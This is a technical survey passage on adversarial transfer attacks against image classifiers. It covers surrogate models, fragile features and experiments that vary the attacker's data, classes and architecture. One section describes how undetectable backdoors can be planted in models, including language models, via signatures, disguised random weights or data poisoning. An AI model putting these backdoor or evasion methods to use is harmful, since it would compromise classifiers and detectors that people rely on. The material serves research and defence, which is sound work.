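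For a linear target, an attacker using a surrogate must move an input $1/\cos\theta$ times as far to cross the decision boundary as an attacker who knows the weights. That is about 4% farther when the cosine is 0.96 and twice as far when it is 0.5.

The result changes if the budget limits each pixel value separately, as in the panda example. The attacker then uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. The surrogate $(4,3)$ has the same signs as the target's gradient $(3,4)$, so it gives the best possible attack. A step based on the surrogate $(4,-3)$ now lowers the loss, changing it by $3\epsilon - 4\epsilon = -\epsilon$, while the best step would raise it by $7\epsilon$.

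Demontis and colleagues extended the argument to models that are not linear by treating the loss as a straight line near the input. If $\ell$ is the target's loss and $\hat{\ell}$ the surrogate's, the rise in the target's loss is approximately

$$\Delta\ell = \epsilon\,\frac{\nabla\hat{\ell}\cdot\nabla\ell}{\lVert\nabla\hat{\ell}\rVert} \leq \epsilon\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert$$

The right-hand side is the rise in loss that an attacker with the target's weights would get. It depends only on the target, so a target whose loss changes slowly limits the damage from every surrogate. Demontis and colleagues add that a surrogate is less reliable if its loss would look very different after training on another sample of the same data, because the attack may then exploit a quirk of that surrogate. Their experiments on digits and Android malware support the analysis.

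The bound holds only where the straight-line approximation is accurate. A model with gradient masking may have a gradient close to zero at the input and still make errors a short distance away. The formula then predicts that no attack can do much, but an attacker may find those errors by using a surrogate with a more informative gradient.

A surrogate can also reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Chen and colleagues note that two scores are enough to measure how fast the loss rises in any chosen direction. An attacker with ten surrogates could therefore test all ten gradients on the target with 20 queries and keep the best one. Estimating the full gradient for a 224 by 224 image would take 301,056 queries.

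The attacker doesn't need to find the target's gradient exactly. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that if an attacker accepts a fraction $\alpha$ of the largest possible rise in loss, up to $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions achieve it, provided the input has that many dimensions. For one fifth of the largest rise, there are up to 25. They found an average of 44 such directions that fooled one network trained on handwritten digits, and about 25 of these also fooled a deeper network.

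Two unrelated directions in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 colour image. If surrogates work, something other than chance must therefore make their gradients resemble the target's.

### When the data make attacks transfer

One possible reason is that both models learned from similar data. Tramèr and colleagues proved a version of this for an attack that uses no surrogate. The attacker averages the examples in each of two classes, then shifts every input in the direction from its own class's average to the other's. This requires labelled data from the same source as the target's training data, but no knowledge of the model.

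The theorem covers any classifier that turns an input $x$ into features $\phi(x)$ and then applies a linear model to them. Most neural networks have this form, with all the layers except the last computing the features. The attack provably fools the classifier on some inputs under two conditions. The final linear model must point roughly from one class average to the other, as measured in the features. The features must also preserve the direction of the attack. If $r$ is the change to the input, the resulting change in the features is

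$$\phi(x+r) - \phi(x) = \alpha\,\delta_\phi + \beta\,\delta_\phi^{\perp}$$

where $\delta_\phi$ is half the difference between the class averages and $\delta_\phi^{\perp}$ is perpendicular to it. The part that moves the input towards the wrong class has to be large enough compared with the sideways part, $\beta$.

Tramèr and colleagues tried the attack on four models that tell handwritten 3s from 7s:

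| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Features preserve the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | no |

The convolutional network still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The theorem guarantees only a nonzero probability that the attack succeeds, and the much higher rates in the table come from experiment.

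The same paper shows with a counterexample that attacks do not always transfer between accurate but vulnerable models. On the ordinary 3s and 7s, one-step gradient attacks transferred between a linear and a quadratic model more than 60% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues then altered two pixels in the centre of each image, giving them opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. A linear model cannot use this clue because neither pixel is informative by itself, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the class from the sign of the product.

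After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool. The usual perturbation fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two pixels had the same sign fooled the quadratic one. Neither attack worked on the other model. The example proves that attacks aren't guaranteed to transfer between models trained for the same task on the same data. However, the clue is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset contains something similar.

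Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offered a more general explanation of why models usually do share weaknesses. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, and scale it so that its average is zero. With the two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

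$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \geq \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

Some features help a model predict the label on ordinary inputs but are fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can reverse them. Standard training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, including those that people cannot see. If the fragile features are properties of the data, separately trained models will tend to learn the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses them in one model will also reverse them in another.

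To test whether adversarial perturbations are meaningless noise, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every image appeared to have the wrong label. They chose a new class for each image in CIFAR-10 and changed the image slightly so that a standard model put it in that class. A person would see, for example, a picture of a dog labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new model on these images with the new labels. If the perturbations were noise, the new model should have learned nothing useful about real cats.

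The model classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were random, compared with 95.3% for normal training and 10% for guessing. A small part of this accuracy could have come from visible features that the perturbations had also strengthened. Ilyas and colleagues therefore made a second version in which the old class determined the new one, so that all dogs might become cats. Visible features then pointed consistently to the wrong answer, and the model still got 43.7% of test images right.

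They linked this to transfer by training five architectures on the second kind of dataset, with perturbations made for a network called ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from those images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinary model of the same architecture. We would expect this if transfer depends on shared fragile features, although five architectures are a small sample.

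The account also explains why similar data can be a fair substitute for the weights. The attacker needs to know which fragile features the target uses, and a surrogate trained on similar data has probably learned many of them. The counterexample is consistent with this account, since the linear and quadratic models each relied on a feature that the other did not use.

However, fragile features are not the only source of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer and from which a new model learns nothing useful. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes later research in which fragile features helped in supervised learning but did poorly in self-supervised learning, which needs no labels, or when carried over to other tasks. This suggests that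 fragile features may be less a property of the data alone than Ilyas and colleagues supposed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) offers a rival account. Superposition is a network's ability to represent more features than it has neurons.

### Weaknesses that nobody can find from the weights

Cryptographic results show that even an attacker who has the model's weights can fail to find adversarial examples that exist near every input. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) examined whether a developer could protect a model by making its adversarial examples infeasible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) used a related idea to show how a dishonest developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden weakness that the developer can exploit later.

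Their simplest construction uses a digital signature scheme, which has a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. The developer adds a signature checker to an existing classifier and treats part of each input, such as the least significant digits of its values, as a possible signature of the rest. If the signature is invalid, as it almost always is, the classifier works normally. If it is valid, the checker changes the answer. The developer has the secret key, so they can sign any input by changing only those digits.

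Someone with the weights can read the checker and the public key but cannot feasibly produce a valid signature. Any efficient method for finding an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original could also be used to forge signatures, so the signing key is more useful to a real attacker than the weights. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. It doesn't contradict the result that an ideal attacker with the weights finds every weakness, because an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every signature.

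The construction protects only the planted weakness. If the original classifier has ordinary adversarial examples, as current image classifiers do, PGD can still find them. The checker is also visible, so a careful inspector might notice and remove it.

Goldwasser and colleagues' other main construction hides the backdoor itself. It applies to a network with one hidden layer, where the developer draws the hidden weights at random and trains only the output layer. A dishonest developer draws the hidden weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. No efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with all the weights and the training data, unless certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are easier than cryptographers believe. But every attack adds the same secret vector to the input, so anyone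 who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to get the vector and use it on any other input.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combined the advantages of both constructions. Its backdoors cannot be detected from the weights, and seeing them used does not help anyone else trigger them. This requires the stronger assumption that a developer can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The developer must also release the network in scrambled form.

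A user may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues proposed averaging a model's answers over many noisy copies of each input, which works if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proved that a user can remove some backdoors with query access alone if the true labels have a suitable mathematical structure.

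How the developer plants the backdoor also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. Because the training procedure is itself a way to learn the secret trigger, someone who has the weights, knows the procedure and holds as many labelled examples as the developer used can run it again and recover the trigger to about the same accuracy. This argument does not apply to the signature and random-weight constructions, because their secret enters through the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko tested two kinds of secret trigger on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger was easy to learn, the backdoor worked and the defender could reconstruct the trigger. When it was cryptographically hard to learn, neither the backdoor nor the defender did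 better than chance.

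## Experiments that vary the training data

An attacker may have the same training examples as the developer, new examples from the same distribution (the same kind of image collected in the same way), or images of the same classes, such as cats and dogs, from a different source. The developer's own training set matches in examples, distribution and classes, so an experiment that gives it to the attacker cannot show which of the three helped.

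Experiments that test each factor separately suggest that training the surrogate on the target model's exact examples matters less than training it on images of similar things, sorted into similar classes. The exception is perhaps when each class has only a few hundred examples.

### The same training set

Many researchers give the attacker the benefit of the target's whole training set without mentioning it. They download two image classifiers from a public library, use one as the surrogate and attack the other. If both networks were trained on ImageNet, the surrogate's weights reflect the target's training data. Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues pointed out in *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy to Improve Standard and Strict Blackbox Attack Transferability* (2020) that a real attacker would have to find a public model trained on the target's data, or get the data and train one. Jalwana,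 Akhtar and colleagues listed 18 published attacks in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) and found that researchers had tested nearly all of them on targets that shared the surrogate's training data.

Inkawhich and colleagues measured what an attacker can do in this favourable case. They attacked a DenseNet-121 using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, both trained on ImageNet, and let each pixel value change by up to 16/255. They tried to make the target give one particular wrong label. An attack on the surrogate's final output (the "output attack" below) succeeded in 3.0% of attempts and caused some error in 44.7%. Their "feature attack", which also changes what the surrogate computes in its intermediate layers, produced the intended label in 57.9% of attempts and some error in 90.9%, although they had chosen the layers by testing on this pair of networks.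 Because a better attack raised targeted success by more than 50 percentage points with the data unchanged, a fair test of the data has to keep the attack fixed.

### Part of the training set

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) gave attackers 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images and let them query the target model for labels. The attackers discarded the original labels, trained a surrogate on the target's labels and ran a gradient attack on the surrogate. The study tested nine recent defences on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Against an attacker with all the training images, seven of the nine defences on each dataset raised accuracy on adversarial examples by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended model.

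The benefit of a defence depended on the attacker's share of the training data, and some defences surprisingly helped more against attackers with more data. One defence distorts each image at random before classifying it. On CIFAR-10 it gave no benefit against attackers with 75% of the data or less, but it raised accuracy by at least 12 points against the attacker with all of it. Another defence rejects an image when several classifiers disagree about it. One version gained only 10.3 points against the attacker with 1% of the data, and much more against stronger attackers. This is probably a result of how Mahmood and colleagues measured the benefit. They subtracted the undefended model's accuracy from the defended model's accuracy under the same attack. A stronger attack lowers the undefended model's accuracy further, which leaves a defence more room to raise it.

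The attackers differed in how much data they had, as well as in how much they shared with the target. An attacker with 1% of CIFAR-10 started with 500 images, and one with all of it started with 50,000. Each then added altered copies, which the target also labeled, until the last surrogate trained on eight times as many images as the attacker started with. If both followed the same schedule, one collected 4,000 labels and the other 400,000. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of having the target's own examples from the benefit of having more images and labels.

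Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, kept the amount of data fixed and allowed no queries. They trained each surrogate and each target on half of a dataset and varied the percentage of examples the two had in common within their shared classes, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. At 0%, the attacker has none of the target's examples but has as many from the same source. They also varied the number of shared classes, but gave both models the same architecture. The attack was PGD with 1,000 steps and a budget of 0.3 per pixel value, which is about 77/255 if the values run from 0 to 1. They measured success by the fall in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes.

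More overlap did not always help. The table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap, from −1 (success falls linearly as overlap increases) to 1 (success rises linearly).

| Dataset | Shared examples | Shared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.43 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | −0.31 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.82 | 0.22 |

On CIFAR-10, attackers did better with none of the target's training examples than with all of them. On Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 100 classes, attackers who shared half the classes and 75% of the examples with the target lowered its accuracy by 35 points, more than with any neighbouring combination, including those with more overlap.

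Richards and colleagues had no explanation for the differences between datasets. The number of examples per class may be the reason. CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST have thousands, so networks trained on separate halves probably learn much the same thing. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each model gets about 250. Two samples that small can differ a good deal, and an attacker whose sample differs from the target's may exploit quirks that the target does not have. Demontis and colleagues' analysis is consistent with this, since it predicts that a surrogate is less reliable when its loss depends heavily on which sample it was trained on. But the four datasets also differ in difficulty, and Richards and colleagues used different networks for them, so this remains a guess. A correlation also measures only how consistently success rises with overlap, and a strong one can accompany a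 small gain.

### New examples from the same source, or a similar one

Most real attackers cannot get the target's training examples but can collect similar ones. Biggio and colleagues studied this case in 2013 with detectors of malicious PDF files. Their limited-knowledge attacker trains a surrogate on similar files, then changes a malicious file, up to a maximum distance from the original, to lower the surrogate's maliciousness score, $\hat{g}(x)$.

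They also found a second use for the data. Gradient descent can wander into a region where the surrogate saw no training examples and its score means little. To prevent this, they added a term that draws the file towards legitimate ones:

$$F(x) = \hat{g}(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)$$

The attacker minimises $F$. The $x_i$ are the $n$ legitimate files the attacker has collected. The function $k$ is large when $x$ is close to $x_i$ and shrinks with distance, at a rate set by $h$. The weight $\lambda$ determines how strongly the altered file should resemble legitimate ones. A larger $\lambda$ makes success more likely but usually means changing the file more.

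This term can help even an attacker who knows the detector's weights. Gradient descent can stop on a flat stretch where the detector still flags the file, and the legitimate examples then provide a direction for the search, although an ideal attacker with the weights would gain nothing from the data. Biggio and colleagues concluded that attackers could easily evade the PDF detectors they tested.

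However, new data rarely come from exactly the same source. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) tests three ways in which a surrogate's training can differ from the target's. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, meaning the proportion of training examples in each class. Each can match or not, which gives eight cases, from C1, where all three match, to C8, where none do.

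They set three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, they collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google, removed duplicates with software and wrong pictures by hand, and kept 10,000 images per set. They trained three architectures on each set at four class balances, from equal classes to a 20/80 split, which made 24 networks per task. They then ran seven gradient and query attacks, using each network as a surrogate against all 24, including itself, and scored only images that the networks had classified correctly before the attack.

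For each attack, Alecci and colleagues chose the strength that fooled the surrogate most often while keeping the images' average structural similarity to the originals at 0.4 or more, where 1 means identical. For most attacks, this allowed changes of between 0.01 and 0.3 per pixel value, so results from two surrogates may reflect different attack strengths. Comparing two targets attacked through the same surrogate avoids this problem.

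The attacks worked best in the four cases where the architectures matched, even when one set of images came from Bing and the other, similar set came from Google. They did much worse when the architectures differed, even when the images came from the same source.

Alecci and colleagues also concluded that a different data source can weaken an attack, but their test does not establish this. They compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. On cats and dogs, the success rates in the two directions differed significantly ($p = 0.01$), although the curves nearly overlapped. Both directions involve a mismatch, so the comparison shows only that one mismatch can be worse than another. To test whether a mismatch weakens attacks, they would need to compare attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Bing-trained and Google-trained targets.

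The class balance of the target's training data affected attacks regardless of what the attacker knew. When the target was trained on four times as many images of women as of men, attacks designed to make it misclassify men succeeded whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. Making it misclassify women was very hard. A network trained mostly on one class probably tends to assign uncertain images to that class, and an attacker benefits from this without knowing the proportions.

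Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, applied the design to five networks that detect artificially altered faces. They kept the classes balanced, which leaves four cases, and allowed changes of up to 9/255. PGD had the highest success rates of the three attacks they tried:

| | Same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked images from FaceForensics++ | 99.6% | 89.8% |
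| Attacked images from Celeb-DF | 65.1% | 66.7% |

The attacker's knowledge of the training data is the same in all four cells, although Serrano and colleagues describe the lower row as showing the effect of not having the target's training data. They trained every surrogate and every target on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and altered videos. Only the images under attack came from Celeb-DF, a different collection. By their formula, the attacker in the lower left cell uses the target network as the surrogate. The fall from 99.6% to 65.1% therefore comes from attacking images from outside the training collection.

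The same distinction matters for defence. Serrano and colleagues retrained the detectors on adversarial examples from all three attacks, each made with the detector's own architecture. For attacks with the same architecture, the average success rate fell from 85.7% to 1.1% on FaceForensics++ images, which resemble the training data, but rose from 53.0% to 59.1% on Celeb-DF images. Testing only on images like the training data would therefore have overstated how well retraining protects the detectors.

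### Partly shared classes

An attacker may know roughly what a model recognises without knowing its exact list of classes. Inkawhich and colleagues tested this by building two sets of images from ImageNet, A and B, with 15 broad classes each. Ten class names appear in both sets, but with different images. "Bird" covers bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies in set A, and house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels in set B. The sets therefore share broad categories such as "bird", but no images and, strictly speaking, no common distribution.

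The target was a DenseNet-121 trained on set B, and the surrogates were ResNet-50 networks trained on three different collections. The budget was again 16/255.

| Surrogate's training data | Includes the target's images | Output attack, chosen label | Feature attack, chosen label | Feature attack, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set B | yes | 21.4% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Set A | no | 11.7% | 63.1% | 77.0% |
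| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | yes | 3.3% | 36.3% | 48.8% |

Without any of the target's images, the feature attack's targeted success rate fell by about 15 percentage points, but the overall error rate it caused fell by only 5. The output attack even caused slightly more errors with set A (37.8%) than with set B (33.5%).

The surrogate trained on all of ImageNet did far worse, although its training data included every image the target had learned from. A different version of the feature attack raised its targeted success to 45.5%, still well below the result from set A. Swapping the roles of the two sets gave the same order. Sharing the target's exact training examples therefore doesn't explain which surrogate works better. The ImageNet surrogate seems to do worse because it divides images more finely. The features it uses to tell a junco from a robin may be of little use for making another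 network classify a fish as a bird. Inkawhich and colleagues likewise suggest that the boundaries between the classes were too different to guide the attack.

Attacks also work poorly when the surrogate has too few classes. Against a DenseNet-121 trained on all of ImageNet, attacks made with surrogates trained on set A or B produced the chosen label about 12% of the time, and those made with a surrogate trained on 20 broad classes did so 24% of the time. The rate was 57.9% with the surrogate trained on the full dataset.

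Richards and colleagues found a less regular pattern when they varied the number of shared classes. On CIFAR-100, attackers with fewer classes in common did somewhat better on average, but their results varied more from run to run. This is unsurprising, since with two shared classes the test covers only those two, picked at random. An attacker who has only one chance may care more about this variation than about the average.

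A surrogate may have an easy wrong answer, such as a similar breed of dog, that doesn't exist in the target. A masked version of PGD is meant to keep the attack from relying on one such class. At each of 250 steps, it hides a random selection of the surrogate's classes and works out the best change, repeats this 100 times, and averages the results. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, success no longer depended much on the number of shared classes and rose steadily with the proportion of training examples the two models had in common. An attacker could therefore estimate the worst case by testing the masked attack on two models of their own that have few classes and no examples in common.

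Richards and colleagues also report that adversarial training sometimes made the target less accurate under attack, by up to 5.9 percentage points, and that this drop grew as the surrogate and target shared fewer classes. But they adversarially trained the surrogate as well as the target, so a better surrogate may have made the attacks stronger.

Jalwana and colleagues studied universal attacks, in which the attacker prepares perturbations that work on many images rather than a separate one for each. They collected images from Flickr and Google, trained surrogates on up to 25 classes, ten of which ImageNet lacks, and then trained another network to generate perturbations that fooled the surrogates. The targets were three public ImageNet classifiers. For comparison, they repeated the attack with public ImageNet classifiers as surrogates. The table shows the average fall in the targets' accuracy,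 in percentage points:

| Architectures of the surrogates | Web images, about 25 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18 | 53.9 | 57.8 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, VGG-11, VGG-16 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| MobileNet-V3, DenseNet-121, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 58.1 | 71.9 |

The attacker without the target's data lost between 4 and 14 points. Some of that loss may come from having 25 classes instead of 1,000, because the two columns differ in both respects. With the first group of architectures and only web images, accuracy fell by 33.6 points with 2 classes, 40.3 with 14 and 53.9 with about 25. Each class added about 1,000 training images, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes either. In the last group, the surrogates with 14 classes did slightly better than those with 25. The paper states no perturbation budget for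 these attacks, so the figures can be compared only with each other.

Even with "no shared data", the attacker's images here are similar to the target model's. ImageNet's creators also collected its photographs from the web, so an attacker who searches for "warplane" will get very similar pictures.

### No shared classes

Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?*, used a stand-in class to make targeted attacks when the surrogate has no class that corresponds to the label the attacker wants. The attacker first sends some of their own ordinary images to the target and records the labels. If the target labels most lizards "snake", the attacker alters a picture so that the surrogate classifies it as a lizard, and expects the target to label it "snake". This takes a small number of label queries, all before the attack begins, and a sensible attacker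 could guess many of these pairs of classes without any queries. The pairs also stayed much the same across target architectures, so they seem to come from the data.

They divided 30 broad ImageNet classes between the surrogates and six targets, with no class or image in common and a budget of 16/255. These are some of the average results for the feature attack:

| Label the attacker wants | Stand-in class | Chosen label | Any error |
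|---|---|---|---|
| either of two groups of dogs | spaniel | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| large vehicle | small vehicle | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| snake | lizard | 56.5% | 69.8% |
| beetle | spider | 5.7% | 45.9% |
| large vehicle | boat | 2.1% | 59.9% |

The attack worked when the surrogate had a class that closely resembled the wanted one. It mostly failed when the two classes were less similar, even though the target model had often given the wanted label to ordinary images of the surrogate's class. In a second split, with all the dogs on one side and all the cats and road vehicles on the other, the best pair of classes reached a success rate of 44.8%. Success also depended on the starting image. Turning a monkey into a "snake" worked 84% of the time, compared with 32% for clothing.

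Inkawhich and colleagues compare their best results with the roughly 50% success rate that targeted attacks achieve between ImageNet models with identical classes. The comparison favors the new attack, because hitting one label out of 15 is easier than hitting one out of 1,000.

A harder test used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack three models trained on Places365, a dataset of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. About ten classes appear in both datasets. For each of the 20 pairs of classes tested, the attack caused errors on at least 75% of images, but its success at producing the chosen label varied widely. It was 80.8% for "shoe shop", which exists in both datasets, 59.5% for "campsite", with mountain tents as the ImageNet substitute, and 6.6% for "hot spring", with geysers as the substitute. These results suggest that an attacker can cause errors using surrogates trained on quite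 different data, but needs a similar class in that data to produce a particular label.

This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features. If networks learn the same barely visible patterns from any images of scales or fur, a surrogate can learn them from images of lizards as well as from images of snakes.

### A few seed images

An attacker with hardly any data can use the target's answers to make up for it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed the standard method in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), and Mahmood and colleagues adopted it for their attackers. It goes as follows:

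1. Collect a few seed images of roughly the right kind.
2. Ask the target to label them.
3. Train a surrogate on the images and the target's labels.
4. Make an altered copy of every image, add the copies to the collection and return to step 2.

The alteration in step 4 resembles the one-step gradient attack:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x S_{O(x)}(x)\big)$$

Here $O(x)$ is the label the target gave to $x$, and $S_{O(x)}(x)$ is the surrogate's score for that label. Mahmood and colleagues used a step size $\lambda$ of 0.1 in their experiments. Each step moves the image in a direction that changes the surrogate's score quickly, so the target's label for the new image reveals more about where the two models differ than its label for a randomly altered image would. The new images don't have to look like natural photographs, because they are used only to learn how the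 target behaves.

The collection doubles in each round, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds, and the attacker queries the target once for each image. The attacker needs no training examples from the developer, but does need to know what kind of input the target takes and which labels it returns. This is one of the few attacks in Jalwana and colleagues' list in which the surrogate shared no training data with the target.

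An attacker can make some changes to an image without any data or a surrogate. Alecci and colleagues tried blurring, two kinds of noise, removing the colour, inverting it and covering part of the picture with a black square. They compared each change with each of their seven other attacks in all eight DUMB cases, for a total of 336 comparisons per task. The simple changes won 79 times on bicycles and motorbikes, 81 times on cats and dogs, and 101 times on men and women. The black square was the most effective, though it altered the pictures most visibly. Most of these wins came when the surrogate had a different architecture from the target.

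## Experiments that vary the architecture

In Alecci and colleagues' tests, using a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's weakened the attack more than using one trained on images from a different search engine. But even an attacker who knows the architecture and has the training data usually doesn't know the random numbers used in training, so a rebuilt copy has different weights.

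### Attackers who lack only the weights

Mądry and colleagues measured what this difference costs the attacker. With their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network as the target, they ran the same seven-step PGD attack, with changes of up to 8/255, on the target and on two other networks with the same architecture and data:

| Network used to make the adversarial examples | Target's accuracy |
|---|---|
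| None (ordinary images) | 87.3% |
| The target itself | 50.0% |
| A copy trained in the same way from different random weights | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on ordinary images | 86.0% |

The attacker who had the target's weights lowered its accuracy by 37 points, and the attacker who had a similarly trained copy lowered it by 23. The copy trained on ordinary images was almost useless for the attack, even though it had the same architecture as the target.

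The experiments on handwritten digits also included a surrogate with a different convolutional architecture. After a 40-step PGD attack, the target's accuracy was 93.2% when the attacker had its weights, 96.0% when the attacker used a surrogate with the same architecture, and 96.4% when the surrogate's architecture was different. Knowing the architecture therefore lowered the target's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, though the target resisted all these attacks so well that there was little room for a difference.

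An attack computed on a copy of a network can even work better than one computed on the network itself. Mądry and colleagues attacked a network trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Seven steps of PGD using its own weights reduced its accuracy to 4.1%, while the same attack computed on an independently trained copy reduced it to 0.0%. One possible reason is that a very confident network can have a cross-entropy gradient too small to guide the attack. If so, an attacker with the weights could have closed the gap by choosing another attack loss.

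These figures are averages, but an attacker who gets only one attempt needs to know whether a particular image will work. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system who couldn't accept a 20% chance of detection. They gave their attacker the target's training data, architecture and training algorithm. They trained one surrogate and 100 targets that differed only in their random starting weights, then made 100 adversarial examples from each of many test images.

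On average, an example fooled 8% of the targets for handwritten digits and 36% of those for CIFAR-10. Katzir and Elovici then made a matching set of CIFAR-10 examples with a second surrogate, which differed from the first only in its starting weights. Among examples that fooled at least one target, the two surrogates gave the same result only 27% of the time. They concluded that predicting whether a given example will transfer is practically impossible without the target's weights, and that the threat from transfer attacks is much smaller than people think.

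The low success rates partly reflect the choice of attack, which stops very close to the surrogate's decision boundary. A larger change would probably transfer more often. The experiments also don't rule out predicting which examples will transfer, because an attacker with this much knowledge could train 100 copies of the target, test each example on all of them and send only one that fools nearly every copy. Very few of the digit images produced examples that fooled 80% of the targets, so this attacker would need a choice of starting images, which the person at the airport, with only one face, doesn't have.

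Katzir and Elovici also sent the digit examples to 100 random forests, which classify an image by checking its pixel values against thresholds in many decision trees. The average success rate rose from 8% to 74%, even though the forests were a completely different kind of model from the surrogate. The forests were probably just easier to fool with small changes to an image.

### From convolutional networks to transformers

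Until about 2020, nearly all the image classifiers in these experiments were convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters across the image, so their early layers respond to local patterns such as edges, and only later layers combine information from distant parts of the image. A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the image into square patches and uses a calculation called attention to combine information from all of them, starting in the first layer.

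Other designs fall between the two. PiT is a transformer that shrinks its grid of patches from stage to stage, as convolutional networks do. Swin limits attention to small windows of neighbouring patches, and Visformer uses convolutions in some layers and attention in others.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, compared more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions: 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255 and, for attacks that accept any wrong label, ten steps. The table gives the success rates of three of them. The baseline uses four convolutional networks together as surrogates, and the other two attacks use only ResNet-50. The momentum attack carries part of the previous steps' gradients into each new step, and OPS, a recent method, combines gradients from many randomly altered versions of the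 image.

| Target | Baseline, four surrogates | Momentum, ResNet-50 | OPS, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 57.9% | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 99.9% | 53.4% | 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.5% | 37.4% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 32.2% | 14.5% | 90.6% |
| PiT | 52.6% | 22.5% | 95.3% |
| Swin | 65.3% | 28.1% | 96.3% |
| Visformer | 67.5% | 26.2% | 97.1% |

The four convolutional networks are the baseline's surrogates, so its near-perfect results on them do not measure transfer. In the momentum column, which gives a fairer comparison, an attack made using ResNet-50 fooled the other convolutional networks 37% to 58% of the time and the transformers 15% to 28% of the time.

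The baseline worked best on Visformer and Swin, the transformers most similar in design to convolutional networks, and worst on ViT, the least similar. This fits the idea that networks with similar designs learn similar fragile features, but the four transformers probably also differ in size and training.

The OPS column suggests that architecture matters less than results from older attacks implied. The attacker has the same surrogate as in the momentum column and knows nothing more about the target, yet success against ViT rises from 14.5% to 90.6%, and the gap between VGG-16 and ViT shrinks from 43 points to 8. Much of the apparent disadvantage of not knowing the architecture therefore came from a weak attack algorithm. OPS probably needs far more computation, since Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks gain their strength by calculating gradients for many altered copies of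 each image.

Forcing a particular wrong label is harder. In that test, the baseline ensemble succeeded on less than 1% of images against each of the four transformers. L2T, the best attack from a single ResNet-50, reached 41.5% on ViT and between 75% and 94% on the other three. L2T chooses a new combination of image transformations at each step.

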